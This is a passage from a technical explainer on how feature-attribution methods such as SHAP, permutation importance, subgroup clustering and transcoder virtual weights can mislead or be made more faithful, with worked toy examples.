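Here a(x1) is the average output when x1 is fixed and x2 varies over its values in the data, b(x2) is the average when x2 is fixed and x1 varies, and m is the average output over the data. At the point (1, 0), x2 varies over 0, 0, 1 and −1, which gives outputs of 1, 1, −3 and −3, so a(1) = −1. Both m and b(0) are 0, so the SHAP value is ½ · (−1) + ½ · 1 = 0. It is also 0 at the other three points.

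x2 gets all the credit, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5. An analyst who trusted the ranking would keep x2, which is unnecessary on this data, and discard x1, which determines every output. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) similarly warns, citing earlier work on classifiers, that exact SHAP values can rank a feature with no influence on a prediction above the most influential one.

The failure comes from the outputs of −3, which the network produces on the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). These inputs never occur in the data, so training barely constrains the outputs there. The variant of SHAP that breaks the links between features evaluates the network on such inputs because it mixes values from different examples. An exact cancellation is unlikely to arise by accident, but someone could arrange one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that Slack and colleagues used the same weakness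 in 2020 to make an unfair model look fair.

### Averaging over the extended support

Checking SHAP values on unrealistic inputs as well solves this problem. The support is the set of inputs that can occur, and the extended support contains every combination of values that the features can take individually. For the four-point ring, the extended support has nine points. At (1, 1), the SHAP value of x1 is ½ · (−1) + ½ · (−3) = −2, so the network depends on x1.

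Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature is safe to discard over the extended support if and only if its SHAP value is zero at every point in that support. When this holds, the feature is also safe to discard on the real data, which lie inside the extended support.

With two features, the proof takes a few lines. If SHAP(1) is zero everywhere on the extended support, the formula above gives

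f(x1, x2) = b(x2) + m − a(x1)

If we hold x1 fixed and average both sides over x2, the left side becomes a(x1), so a(x1) = (average of b) + m − a(x1). Then a(x1) is half of a constant, so it cannot vary with x1, and f depends only on x2. The argument fails on the ring because the averaging step uses points outside the data, where the equation need not hold.

With more features, the SHAP value is still a difference between two averages, one over subsets that include the feature and one over subsets that leave it out. The second average cannot depend on the feature, so if the SHAP value is zero everywhere, the first cannot depend on it either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this averaging is reversible and that reversing it cannot introduce a dependence on the feature, so the network must ignore the feature. They prove reversibility, the difficult part, using Lie algebra, by finding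 coordinates in which every averaging step becomes a triangular matrix and the combined matrix has only positive numbers on its diagonal.

Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. It uses the extended distribution, in which each feature keeps its own distribution but varies independently of the others. Suppose that a network has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and that a feature's mean absolute SHAP value over this distribution is at most ε. Some function of the other features then matches the network with a mean squared error below

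d² · ε

This guarantee is weak when there are many features. Always predicting 0.5 already gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so with 20 features the theorem is informative only if ε is below about 0.0006.

Most software doesn't compute SHAP values exactly. KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, estimates them with a weighted linear regression over subsets of features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP's scores, with an extra term for the distance between those scores and the values KernelSHAP would approach with unlimited data. The bound holds even if those values aren't close to the true SHAP values.

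The change in practice is simple:

1. Shuffle each column of the data table independently.
2. Run KernelSHAP on the shuffled table, using it both for the inputs to explain and for the baselines.
3. Average the absolute scores for each feature.

### The price of unrealistic inputs

Shuffling every column produces impossible examples. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A network's outputs for such people are extrapolations, and a feature may score highly only because of them. On the four-point ring, x1 and x2 both score 0.5 after averaging over the extended distribution. These scores no longer suggest that x1 can be discarded, but they don't show that x2 is unnecessary on the real data.

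An analyst who discards only features with scores of exactly zero may keep a feature needlessly but will not discard one that matters. This is less certain for small nonzero scores, because the theorem limits the average error over the extended distribution, and real inputs may be a small part of that distribution. The guarantee is weakest when features are strongly correlated. For example, if two features each take 100 equally common values and always agree, real inputs make up 100 of the 10,000 combinations, so the error on real data could be up to 100 times the average error.

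Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for discarding features, and do not recommend their procedure as a first choice. They aim to give a common practice a sound basis.

### How correlated features share or hide importance

When features are correlated, discarding all those with low scores can lose information even if every score is correct. Suppose a dataset contains ten copies of one measurement and the network outputs their average. Each copy gets a tenth of the SHAP value that a single copy would get, so a threshold could remove all ten. Discarding one copy is safe on real data because the others determine its value, but discarding all ten loses the measurement. It is therefore safer to discard one feature at a time and recompute the scores after each removal.

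A network may also rely on one of two correlated features and ignore the other. *Near-axis quasi-isodynamic database* (2026), which studies magnetic fields for fusion, warns that the ignored feature then looks unimportant even if it carries the same information.

Zheng and Raskutti (2026) show in *MinShap* how redundant features can receive credit. In their example, x2 is x1 plus noise, x3 is x2 plus noise, and the outcome is x3 plus noise, where x1 and the noise terms each have a variance of 1. Once x3 is known, x1 and x2 add no information about the outcome. But the Shapley formula divides the explained variance of 3 into about 0.33 for x1, 0.83 for x2 and 1.83 for x3. It credits x1 and x2 because they help predict the outcome when x3 is missing.

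To fix this, they replace the average over subsets with the minimum, which gives 0, 0 and 1. This requires that if a feature is useless alongside some set of features, it stays useless when more are added. The two fair coins whose outcome is 1 when they land differently violate this condition. Each coin is useless alone, so its minimum is zero, but both are needed to predict the outcome. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assumption.

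Correlation with another feature can also lower a necessary feature's score. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) considers an outcome Z · W plus noise, where Z and W are independent with a variance of 1, and a third feature Q that is correlated with Z but does not affect the outcome. None of the three helps to predict the outcome on its own. If Q has a correlation of 0.9 with Z, removing Z from the full set reduces the explained variance by only 0.19, because Q can largely replace Z. Removing W reduces it by 1, and removing Q does not reduce it. The Shapley formula gives about 0.23 to Z, 0.64 to W and 0.14 to Q.

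### Measuring the loss directly

Several methods measure how much a feature reduces the prediction error instead of how it moves the output:

- Permutation importance is the rise in error when the analyst shuffles the feature's values among the examples.
- Conditional permutation importance is the rise in error when the analyst replaces each value with another that could occur alongside the example's other features.
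- Retraining, also called leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, compares the error with that of a new model trained without the feature.
- SAGE applies the Shapley formula to the reduction in error from knowing each subset of features.

On the four-point ring, with squared error, targets equal to the network's outputs and a perfect learner for retraining, these are the scores:

| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
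| Mean absolute SHAP value over the data | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value over the extended distribution | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance | 3 | 4 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 1 | 0 |
| Retraining | 0.5 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional version | 0.5 | 0 |

Plain permutation ranks x2 first because it creates the same impossible inputs as SHAP. The last three methods use only realistic combinations and correctly show that x2 is unnecessary.

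Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, prove that conditional permutation gives exactly twice the retraining score for squared error and the best possible predictor. The scores differ because retraining replaces an unknown value with its best guess, while permutation replaces it with a random draw, and the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance.

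SAGE is less suitable for discarding features. In an example from Reyero Lobo and colleagues, the outcome depends only on x1, but x2 has a correlation of 0.6 with x1. The conditional version of SAGE, which fills in missing features according to their correlations, gives x2 half of 0.6², or 18 per cent of the explained variance. A version that breaks the correlations would give x2 nothing if the model did not use it, but that version again requires unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey also caution against using a global Shapley score as a rule for selecting features.

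Conditional permutation is hard to carry out. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, predict the feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors and add them back to the predictions. This fails on the ring because the best prediction of x1 is 0 whatever x2 is, so shuffling the errors is the same as shuffling x1. Their alternative draws values from similar examples grouped by a random forest, which could separate the points with x2 = 0 from the rest. Borgonovo and colleagues transform each feature to follow a normal distribution before shuffling the errors. This keeps each value within its observed range, but it reproduces the data distribution only if the features' dependence has a form called a Gaussian copula, which the ring lacks.

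Retraining avoids having to model the features, but it requires a new model for each feature, and the result depends on the learning algorithm. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested retraining on simulated data, telling each method how many features were relevant. When the outcome consisted only of interactions, boosted trees and pretrained tabular models identified about 80 per cent of the relevant features, while a linear method identified 37 per cent.

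### Discarding for this network or for any model

A feature may be unnecessary for predicting the outcome even though a particular network uses it. Suppose the outcome is x1, x2 has a correlation of 0.99 with x1, both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and training has produced the network

f = 0.5 · x1 + 0.5 · x2

| What the analyst does with x2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Leaves it unchanged | 0.005 |
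| Shuffles it | 0.5 |
| Shuffles it conditionally on x1 | 0.005 |
| Sets it to zero | 0.25 |
| Replaces it with its prediction from x1 | 0.00003 |
| Trains a perfect new model without it | 0 |

Chamma and colleagues would call the high permutation importance of x2 a false positive, because x2 adds nothing to what x1 reveals about the outcome. They derive the same rise in error for any linear model that puts some weight on an irrelevant correlated feature, and show that more test data doesn't remove it. However, the score correctly describes this network, since half of the network's response comes through x2. The conditional score of zero correctly describes the data, but it would mislead an engineer who planned to keep the network and replace x2 with zeros.

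The engineer could instead replace x2 with a prediction from x1. Delicado and Peña (2019), in *Understanding complex predictive models with Ghost Variables*, call this prediction a ghost variable and use the change in the model's output as an importance score. The method needs a model that predicts x2, but not a new network. The resulting input can still be unrealistic. On the ring, (0, 1) becomes (0, 0), which never occurs.

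A network may also fail to learn a relationship and so ignore a feature that a better model would use. Even a perfectly faithful score of zero is therefore no reason to stop collecting the feature. Deciding whether to stop requires retraining, preferably with more than one kind of learner. Strongly correlated features are better tested as a group, although *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (2025) points out that false discoveries are then controlled only for the group, not for its members.

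## What do subgroup explanations show that the overall average hides?

A feature can affect every output and still have a signed mean gradient of zero, as x1 does in the example network. Averaging within subgroups can separate the opposite slopes that cancel in the overall average. This adds almost no computation once the analyst has a gradient for each sample.

### Getting every sample's gradient at once

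Software usually runs a network on a batch of samples together. An analyst can get all their gradients from one backward pass by first adding up the outputs:

F = f(A) + f(B) + f(C) + f(D)

The slope of F with respect to sample A's x1 equals the slope of f(A) with respect to x1, because the other three outputs don't depend on A's features. The backward pass therefore returns a separate row of slopes for each sample. Starting from the mean output instead of the sum would divide every slope by 4.

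This fails if the samples interact, as they do under batch normalisation, a common type of layer. In training mode, the layer subtracts the batch's mean from each value and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so a sample's output depends on the rest of its batch. Suppose a network only subtracts the mean, so it outputs x minus the batch's mean x. In a batch of four, raising sample A's x by 1 raises A's output by 3/4 and lowers each of the other outputs by 1/4. The sum of the outputs stays the same, so the backward pass gives every sample a slope of zero. In evaluation mode, the layer uses a fixed mean and standard deviation stored during training, so the samples no longer interact. Switching to this mode before computing attributions avoids the problem.

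Even in evaluation mode, batch normalisation may affect averages of attribution scores within an image. Rao and colleagues smoothed gradient × input maps by averaging the scores of nearby pixels. This made the maps much better at locating the right photograph in a network without batch normalisation, but not in the same network with it. They suggest that batch normalisation scrambles the signs of the contributions by centring the values around zero.

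### Subgroup means and the mix of groups

Different ways of dividing the four samples give different pictures of the example network:

| Group | Mean gradient |
|---|---|
| A and C (x1 positive) | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| B and D (x1 negative) | (−1, 0.5, 2) |
| A, B and C (x3 below 3) | (0.33, 0.5, 0) |
| D (x3 above 3) | (−1, 0.5, 4) |
| A and B | (0, 0.5, 0) |
| C and D | (0, 0.5, 2) |
| All four | (0, 0.5, 1) |

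Splitting the samples by the sign of x1 reveals its two opposite effects, and separating D from the rest shows that x3 matters only for D. Grouping A with B and C with D still hides x1's effects, because its slopes cancel within each group.

The overall mean is the average of the subgroup means, weighted by size:

overall mean = (n1/n) · mean1 + (n2/n) · mean2 + …

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of samples in the two groups, and n is the total. The formula also holds for mean absolute values and mean squares, but not for the maximum.

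A global score can therefore change even when the network doesn't. If 90 per cent of the samples had a positive x1, the mean gradient for x1 would be 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−1) = 0.8 instead of 0. A bank comparing its loan model's global scores from two different years might conclude that the model had changed when only the mix of applicants had. Comparing the subgroup means for the two years would help tell these explanations apart.

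SHAP values for individual examples can also change when the mix of samples changes, because the dataset usually supplies the baselines. If samples like D made up a tenth of the data instead of a quarter, x3's average contribution would fall from 1 to 0.4, and its score in A would change from −1 to −0.4.

*GRANITE* (2026), a framework for explaining regions of the input space, restricts the baselines to the same region as the input being explained. With only A and C as baselines, A's scores are (0.5, 0, 0), and x3 gets no credit because it doesn't distinguish A from C. These scores explain how A differs from the rest of its group, not from the whole dataset. That can be the wrong comparison for an audit, because if a model rejects applicants over 65 for their age, comparing them only with one another will give age little credit.

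### Splitting the input space where effects differ

An analyst can choose groups in advance, by predicted class or by a known attribute such as age. This suits an auditor who must report on particular groups, but the network may behave differently within a group, as it does for A and B. Other methods search for groups in which the network behaves consistently.

One way to find subgroups is to choose splits that minimise the variance of the slopes within each group. Across the four samples, the variances of the three slopes add up to 4. Splitting at x1 = 0 reduces this total to an average of 2 within the groups, and splitting at x3 = 3 reduces it to 0.67. Making both splits reduces it to zero, with A and C in one group and B and D each on their own.

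*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to curves instead of single slopes. A local curve shows how the output for one example changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. A global curve averages the local ones. The paper's method, GADGET, repeatedly splits the input space to make the local curves within each region as similar in shape as possible. In a model of bicycle rentals, the global curve hid that the hour of the day affected predictions differently on working and non-working days.

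GADGET would not split the example network, because the features don't interact and the curve for x1 therefore has the same V shape in every sample. A single average slope hides this shape, but one global curve shows it. Subgroups are necessary when the curves differ between samples. For example, suppose a function equals x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when x1 is negative. The average curve for x2 is flat if both cases are equally common, but splitting the samples at x1 = 0 recovers the two slopes.

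An earlier method by Herbinger and colleagues found separate regions for each feature, which made it hard to interpret several features together. GADGET finds one set of regions for all the chosen features. It can use several kinds of effect curve, including plots of SHAP values against feature values. The rules defining the regions are easy to state, such as "working days". Herbinger and colleagues warn that clustering the curves without such rules can give misleading interpretations.

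Amoukou and Brunel instead group examples by how much worse the prediction becomes when a new model has to do without each feature. They then average these losses within each group. One of their tests used six independent features, evenly spread between −1 and 1, and the function

f = x1 + x2 if x6 ≤ 0, and x3 + x4 if x6 > 0

Over the whole dataset, x1 to x4 are equally important, although only two of them matter for any one example. Leaving aside x6, Amoukou and Brunel took the two highest-scoring features for each example and checked whether they were the right two. The regional scores were right 97 per cent of the time, the global scores 50 per cent and SHAP values 41 per cent. SHAP values did badly because they average over subsets without x6, so they also reflect the rule that doesn't apply to the example.

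The advantage was smaller in a harder test with interactions, at 67 per cent against 50 per cent for the global scores. Their proof that regional scores ignore the other regions requires each group to lie entirely within one region. Otherwise, the error grows in proportion to the share of members from other regions. Because their losses have no sign, they can't separate the two cases of the function that switches between x2 and −x2. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding signed differences in the prediction.

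### Clustering the attributions

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find the different strategies an image classifier uses. SpRAy computes an LRP heatmap for each image, links images with similar heatmaps, and looks for clusters in the resulting network. A person then examines each cluster.

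Applying SpRAy to a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older image-recognition technique, revealed four strategies for recognising horses. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two relied on a source tag, a line of text that appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Individual heatmaps had already shown this shortcut, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a car changed the prediction to "horse".

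SpRAy also exposed a shortcut that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand. A deep network recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding added at the borders to make images square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. This is better evidence of the shortcut than the cluster of heatmaps, since similar heatmaps can share errors.

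Clustering can also recover effects that cancel out in a class average. In simulated data, *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) found one subgroup of a class with a positive average SHAP value for the first feature and a negative one for the second, and another subgroup of the same class with the reverse.

SpRAy has been less reliable when shortcuts are subtle. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on nine datasets with known shortcuts. Most of the datasets had 1,000 training and validation images in total, with only ten in the smallest groups. SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender had to outline the clusters by hand on a plot. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extended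 SpRAy to larger analyses, had already called the number of clusters a critical choice.

In one of Delzer and Bender's datasets, the shortcut for recognising a smile was a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. SpRAy assigned 30 images to a group that really had ten members, and only six of the 30 belonged there. An average over such a group can have the wrong sign. If the six correctly assigned images had a slope of 1 and the other 24 a slope of −1, the group's mean would be −0.6.

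SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a different feature from the one Delzer and Bender had planted. It separated out the tissue images that had a black bar across them, and it grouped portraits by background colour instead of gender. These clusters failed the test, but they may have reflected features the network had learned to use, since both could have correlated with the labels by chance.

### Cohorts of similar examples

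In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019) use subgroups to calculate feature scores for a single target example. In cohort Shapley, the value of a set of features is the mean output of all examples that resemble the target on those features. The Shapley formula then divides the difference in mean output between the target's cohort and the whole dataset among the features. The method uses only observed examples, so it avoids impossible combinations of feature values.

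Suppose two samples are similar on a feature only if they have the same value for it. The mean output of all four samples is 3. Requiring a match with sample D on x1 leaves only D, with an output of 5.5, and so does requiring a match on x3. x1 and x3 therefore each get half of the 2.5 difference between D's output and the mean, or 1.25, while x2 gets nothing. If values of x1 within 1 of each other count as similar, B joins D's cohort for x1, and the cohort's mean output falls to 4. The scores become 0.5 for x1 and 2 for x3.

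Neither result matches the SHAP values of −0.5 and 3, because cohort Shapley measures what a feature's value reveals about the output in the data. It can therefore credit a feature the network never used. Mase and colleagues consider this useful for detecting redlining, where a model discriminates indirectly through other features, but it makes the scores unfaithful in the sense used here. They also note that some cohorts may be very small, and that the scores can cancel to zero when summed over everyone. They propose a squared version to prevent this cancellation.

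### Why average heatmaps are hard to interpret

Averaging heatmaps of photographs pixel by pixel mixes unrelated content, because the same pixel may show a dog's eye in one picture and grass in the next. In a table of loan applicants, by contrast, the same column always contains income. In Lapuschkin and colleagues' example of ships, individual heatmaps highlight the wheelhouse, the sails or the bow, but the average heatmap highlights only the centre of the image.

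Averaging heatmaps makes more sense when the images share a layout. In aligned brain scans, for example, a given part of the brain appears in roughly the same place. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) clusters heatmaps of brain scans with SpRAy and averages them within each cluster.

Rao and colleagues create a shared layout by arranging photographs in grids, as in the DiFull test. Their method, AggAtt, ranks the attribution maps by the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph, then averages them in unequal bins, with narrow ones for the best and worst 2 per cent. Most attribution methods behaved consistently across the middle of the ranking but differed greatly at the extremes, which a single overall average would have hidden. Differences between the top and bottom bins need careful interpretation,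 because sorting would make the top bin look better even if the attributions were scattered at random.

AggAtt shows where attributions fall but not what they fall on. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) uses a segmentation model to label parts of each image, such as "eyes" or "watermark". It averages the attribution within each part, then averages the results for parts with the same name. Hinns and Martens argue that SpRAy would produce a separate cluster for each position in which a watermark appears. This may be why the horse photographs produced separate clusters for source tags in portrait and landscape pictures. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) also combines explanations by object part, but finds the parts by matching each image to similar annotated ones.

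When a part appears in only some images, the analyst must also choose whether to average its scores over just those images or over all images, counting its score as zero where it is absent. In one of Hinns and Martens' experiments, averaging over only the images that contained each part gave a watermark a score of 0.0135 and a horse's mane 0.0051. If the watermark appeared in a fifth of the images and the mane in all of them, averaging over all images would reduce the watermark's score to 0.0027, below the mane's.

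Hinns and Martens trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs. The watermark clearly stood out in the attributions once it was on about 15 per cent of the training zebras, but adding watermarks to the test images had little effect on accuracy until that share passed 25 per cent. The attributions may have given an early warning, or they may have overstated a weak influence. Measuring how much the zebra logit changed when the watermark was removed would help to show which. The experiment also made detection easier by including "watermark" in the list of parts, because a shortcut that isn't listed may never get its own score.

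### Do explanations work equally well for different groups of people?

Averages can also hide differences in explanation quality between groups. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) compared six explanation methods on three datasets and found that these differences were more likely when the model was complex and nonlinear. Integrated gradients and SHAP were among the methods more likely to show them. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2023 study of image classifiers in which Grad-CAM maps were less precisely localised for men than for women.

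The largest of these tests, *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025), applied six attribution methods to five language models, including BERT and GPT-2. It scored the explanations on seven measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Some of the datasets consisted of sentence pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he".

Of 5,040 comparisons between male and female inputs, 72.4 per cent showed a statistically significant difference. In 54.8 per cent, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a small effect. The number of comparisons can't explain this result, since a 5 per cent threshold would produce about 252 false alarms on average if there were no real differences. The differences also appeared in models trained from scratch on balanced sentence pairs. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that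 the explanation methods themselves contribute to the differences.

This conclusion is less secure for the datasets where the task was to identify gender. Suppose a model answers "female" if it finds "she" or "her", and "male" otherwise. Removing "she" changes the answer, but removing "he" does not. A measure based on removing words would give different results for the two groups even if every attribution were perfectly faithful. Balanced training data wouldn't prevent a model from learning this rule.

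The results for COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, are less open to this objection because gender is not the label. The two standard measures of faithfulness still differed significantly between genders in 63 per cent of runs. The figure fell below 40 per cent with versions that partly mask words instead of removing them. The evidence for a gap is therefore reasonably strong, but the gap's size depends on how the test removes information.

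### The costs of looking at subgroups

A subgroup's mean score is exact for the examples in it but may not represent other members of the group well. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so a group of 25 has ten times the margin of a group of 2,500 if their scores vary equally. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images in each of their smallest groups, so measured accuracy in those groups could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. They attribute some odd results to these tiny groups, including cases where methods for removing shortcuts worked better with SpRAy's noisy labels than with the correct ones.

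Testing many groups also produces false discoveries. With 20 groups and ten features there are 200 comparisons, and about ten will look significant at the 5 per cent level even if no real differences exist. Hinns and Martens use the Holm correction when they compare image parts. This correction compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It limits the chance of any false discovery to 5 per cent, but makes real differences harder to detect in small groups.

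Choosing groups after seeing the scores is harder to correct for. If a feature's scores are pure noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, splitting the examples by the sign of their scores gives two groups with means of about 0.8 and −0.8. Repeating the split on new data would give the same result, so replication alone would not reveal the problem. The analyst needs to define the groups by a rule based on the features, such as "x1 is positive", and then compute the scores on examples not used to choose the rule.

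*Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) checks whether groups stay much the same when the data changes slightly. It fits local models of fuel consumption for 157 cars, repeats the clustering 100 times with slightly altered outcomes, and groups the cars that most often end up together. This filters out groups that depend on a single fit. But a stable group may not reflect a distinct strategy. If a feature's slope rises steadily from −1 to 1 across the data, a clustering method may split the examples near zero every time, even though the network's behaviour does not change abruptly there.

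## Can connections inside a language model be read from its weights?

An attribution over a language model's input tokens shows which words affected an answer, but not how. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", both the name and the word "sport" would get credit for the answer "basketball". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found that the two have different effects in an 18-layer model. Internal features that respond to "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of several sports. Features that respond to Jordan and other celebrities raise the score of basketball and lower that of football.

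Weights connect these internal features, so anyone who could read the weights directly would have a global explanation of the model.

### Features in place of neurons

A language model's neurons (its hidden units) are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

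A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate the concepts again. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes it as a two-layer network. The encoder turns the model's activations at one point into the strengths of many features, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, so only a few features are active on any token.

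A transcoder has the same form, but it imitates a computation instead of rebuilding its own input. It takes the input x of an MLP layer, one of the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention layers, and predicts that layer's output:

- activation(i) = ReLU(encoder(i) · x + b(i))
- output = activation(1) · decoder(1) + activation(2) · decoder(2) + … + c

A feature's encoder weights determine when it is active, and its decoder weights determine what it adds to the model's activations. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), the researchers inspected 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

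### Splitting an attribution into text and weights

A transformer keeps a running total of activations for each token, known as the residual stream. Every layer reads this total and adds its own output to it. An early transcoder feature s adds activation(s) · decoder(s), and a later feature t multiplies the total by encoder(t). The direct contribution of s to the input of t is therefore

attribution(s → t) = activation(s) · [decoder(s) · encoder(t)]

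The product in brackets, called the virtual weight, depends only on the weights, while the activation depends on the text. If decoder(s) is (1, 2) and encoder(t) is (3, −1), the virtual weight is 1 · 3 + 2 · (−1) = 1. On a text where s has an activation of 5, s adds 5 · 1 = 5 to the input of t, and on a text where s is inactive, it adds nothing.

Apart from a rescaling step in many models, the split is exact because no activation function comes between the two features. Olden's score is exact in a linear network for the same reason. Dunefsky and colleagues show that SAEs don't allow this split across an MLP layer. The link between a feature before the layer and one after it runs through many neurons, whose slopes change with the text. An experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames also activate it.

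The same multiplication connects tokens to features. For one feature in the model GPT-2 small, the tokens with the highest weights included "kowski", "chenko" and "zyk", which suggests that it responds mainly to Polish surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what another feature responds to without reading any text that activated it. Virtual weights and attributions pointed to a semicolon that followed an opening bracket, a surname and a year, so they guessed that the feature responded to semicolons in citations. The texts that activated it included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

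A virtual weight covers only the direct path. Attention heads also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, in amounts that depend on the text. Ameisen and colleagues add these contributions for one prompt at a time, but they take the attention pattern as given, so their method doesn't explain why the model attended to particular tokens.

### Why large weights can mean nothing

Superposition affects weights as well as features. Suppose a layer must pass on three features unchanged but has only two numbers to carry them. It can give the features three directions at equal angles:

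- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

If the next layer reads along the same directions, each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the other two. The intended computation needs only the three weights of 1. The other six are interference weights, which exist because the three features share only two dimensions.

When feature 1 alone is active with strength 1, features 2 and 3 each receive −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. When features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, each receives only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Interference therefore causes little error if the features rarely occur together, and removing it would reduce the training loss only slightly.

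Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a network of this kind with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each active 2 per cent of the time. They consider two definitions of an interference weight, either as the difference between the observed weight and the ideal weight for the task, or as a weight that can be removed without raising the loss. When they trained a second network from another random seed, the real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

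Interference weights can be as large as some real weights, so ignoring small weights does not always remove them. In a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of intended connections, real and interference weights overlapped strongly in size. The overlap did not last when training continued to convergence, so the result shows that the problem can arise but doesn't establish how common it is. Olah and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

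Larger models show signs of the same problem. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that leads the model to name a game, and many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. They also checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together.

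### Weighting by joint activity

Ameisen and colleagues correct for interference by bringing in data. Expected residual attribution (ERA) multiplies the virtual weight V(s, t) by the average activation of the source, counting only the tokens on which the target is active:

ERA(s → t) = V(s, t) · average of [activation(s) if t is active, otherwise 0]

For a ReLU target, this is the signed mean of gradient × input along the direct path. The target-weighted form, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

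TWERA(s → t) = V(s, t) · average of [activation(s) · activation(t)] / average of activation(t)

The following example has four sources, one ReLU target and four equally common texts. The target's total inputs on these texts are 2, 3, −1 and −1, so its activations are 2, 3, 0 and 0.

| Source | Virtual weight | Activations in the four texts | ERA | TWERA | Effect of removing the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
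| P | 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Q | 0.5 | 2, 4, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 1.6 | Target falls to 1 in texts 1 and 2 |
| R | −5 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | Target rises to 4 in texts 3 and 4 |
| S | 0.01 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.5 | 1 | Target falls by 1 in texts 1 and 2 |

Both scores correctly discard P, whose large weight never affects the target, but they also discard R, which keeps the target off in half of the texts. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA handles inhibition poorly. They also found that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores, as S does here. S does contribute 1 in every text, so its high score is not necessarily a mistake. But because S never varies, it can't explain why the target is active in some texts and not in others.

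For the game-naming feature, ranking by TWERA removed many unrelated concepts and kept the connections that made sense, including one with a feature for ultimate frisbee. This is encouraging but weak evidence of faithfulness, because people judged the connections by whether they looked sensible.

Restricting the domain is another way to avoid unused connections. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition problems, from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights were interpretable without reweighting. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 raised the scores of answers that end in 5. Interventions supported this account. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6 in 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95.

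### A transformer measured weight by weight

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested these ideas on a model small enough to measure in detail, with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its inputs and outputs are tokens, which need no decomposition, so only the MLP layer required a transcoder. They wrote out every connection among tokens, positions, features and output logits, including those through the four attention heads, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

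They measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w from a source with activation s to an output token with probability p, it is

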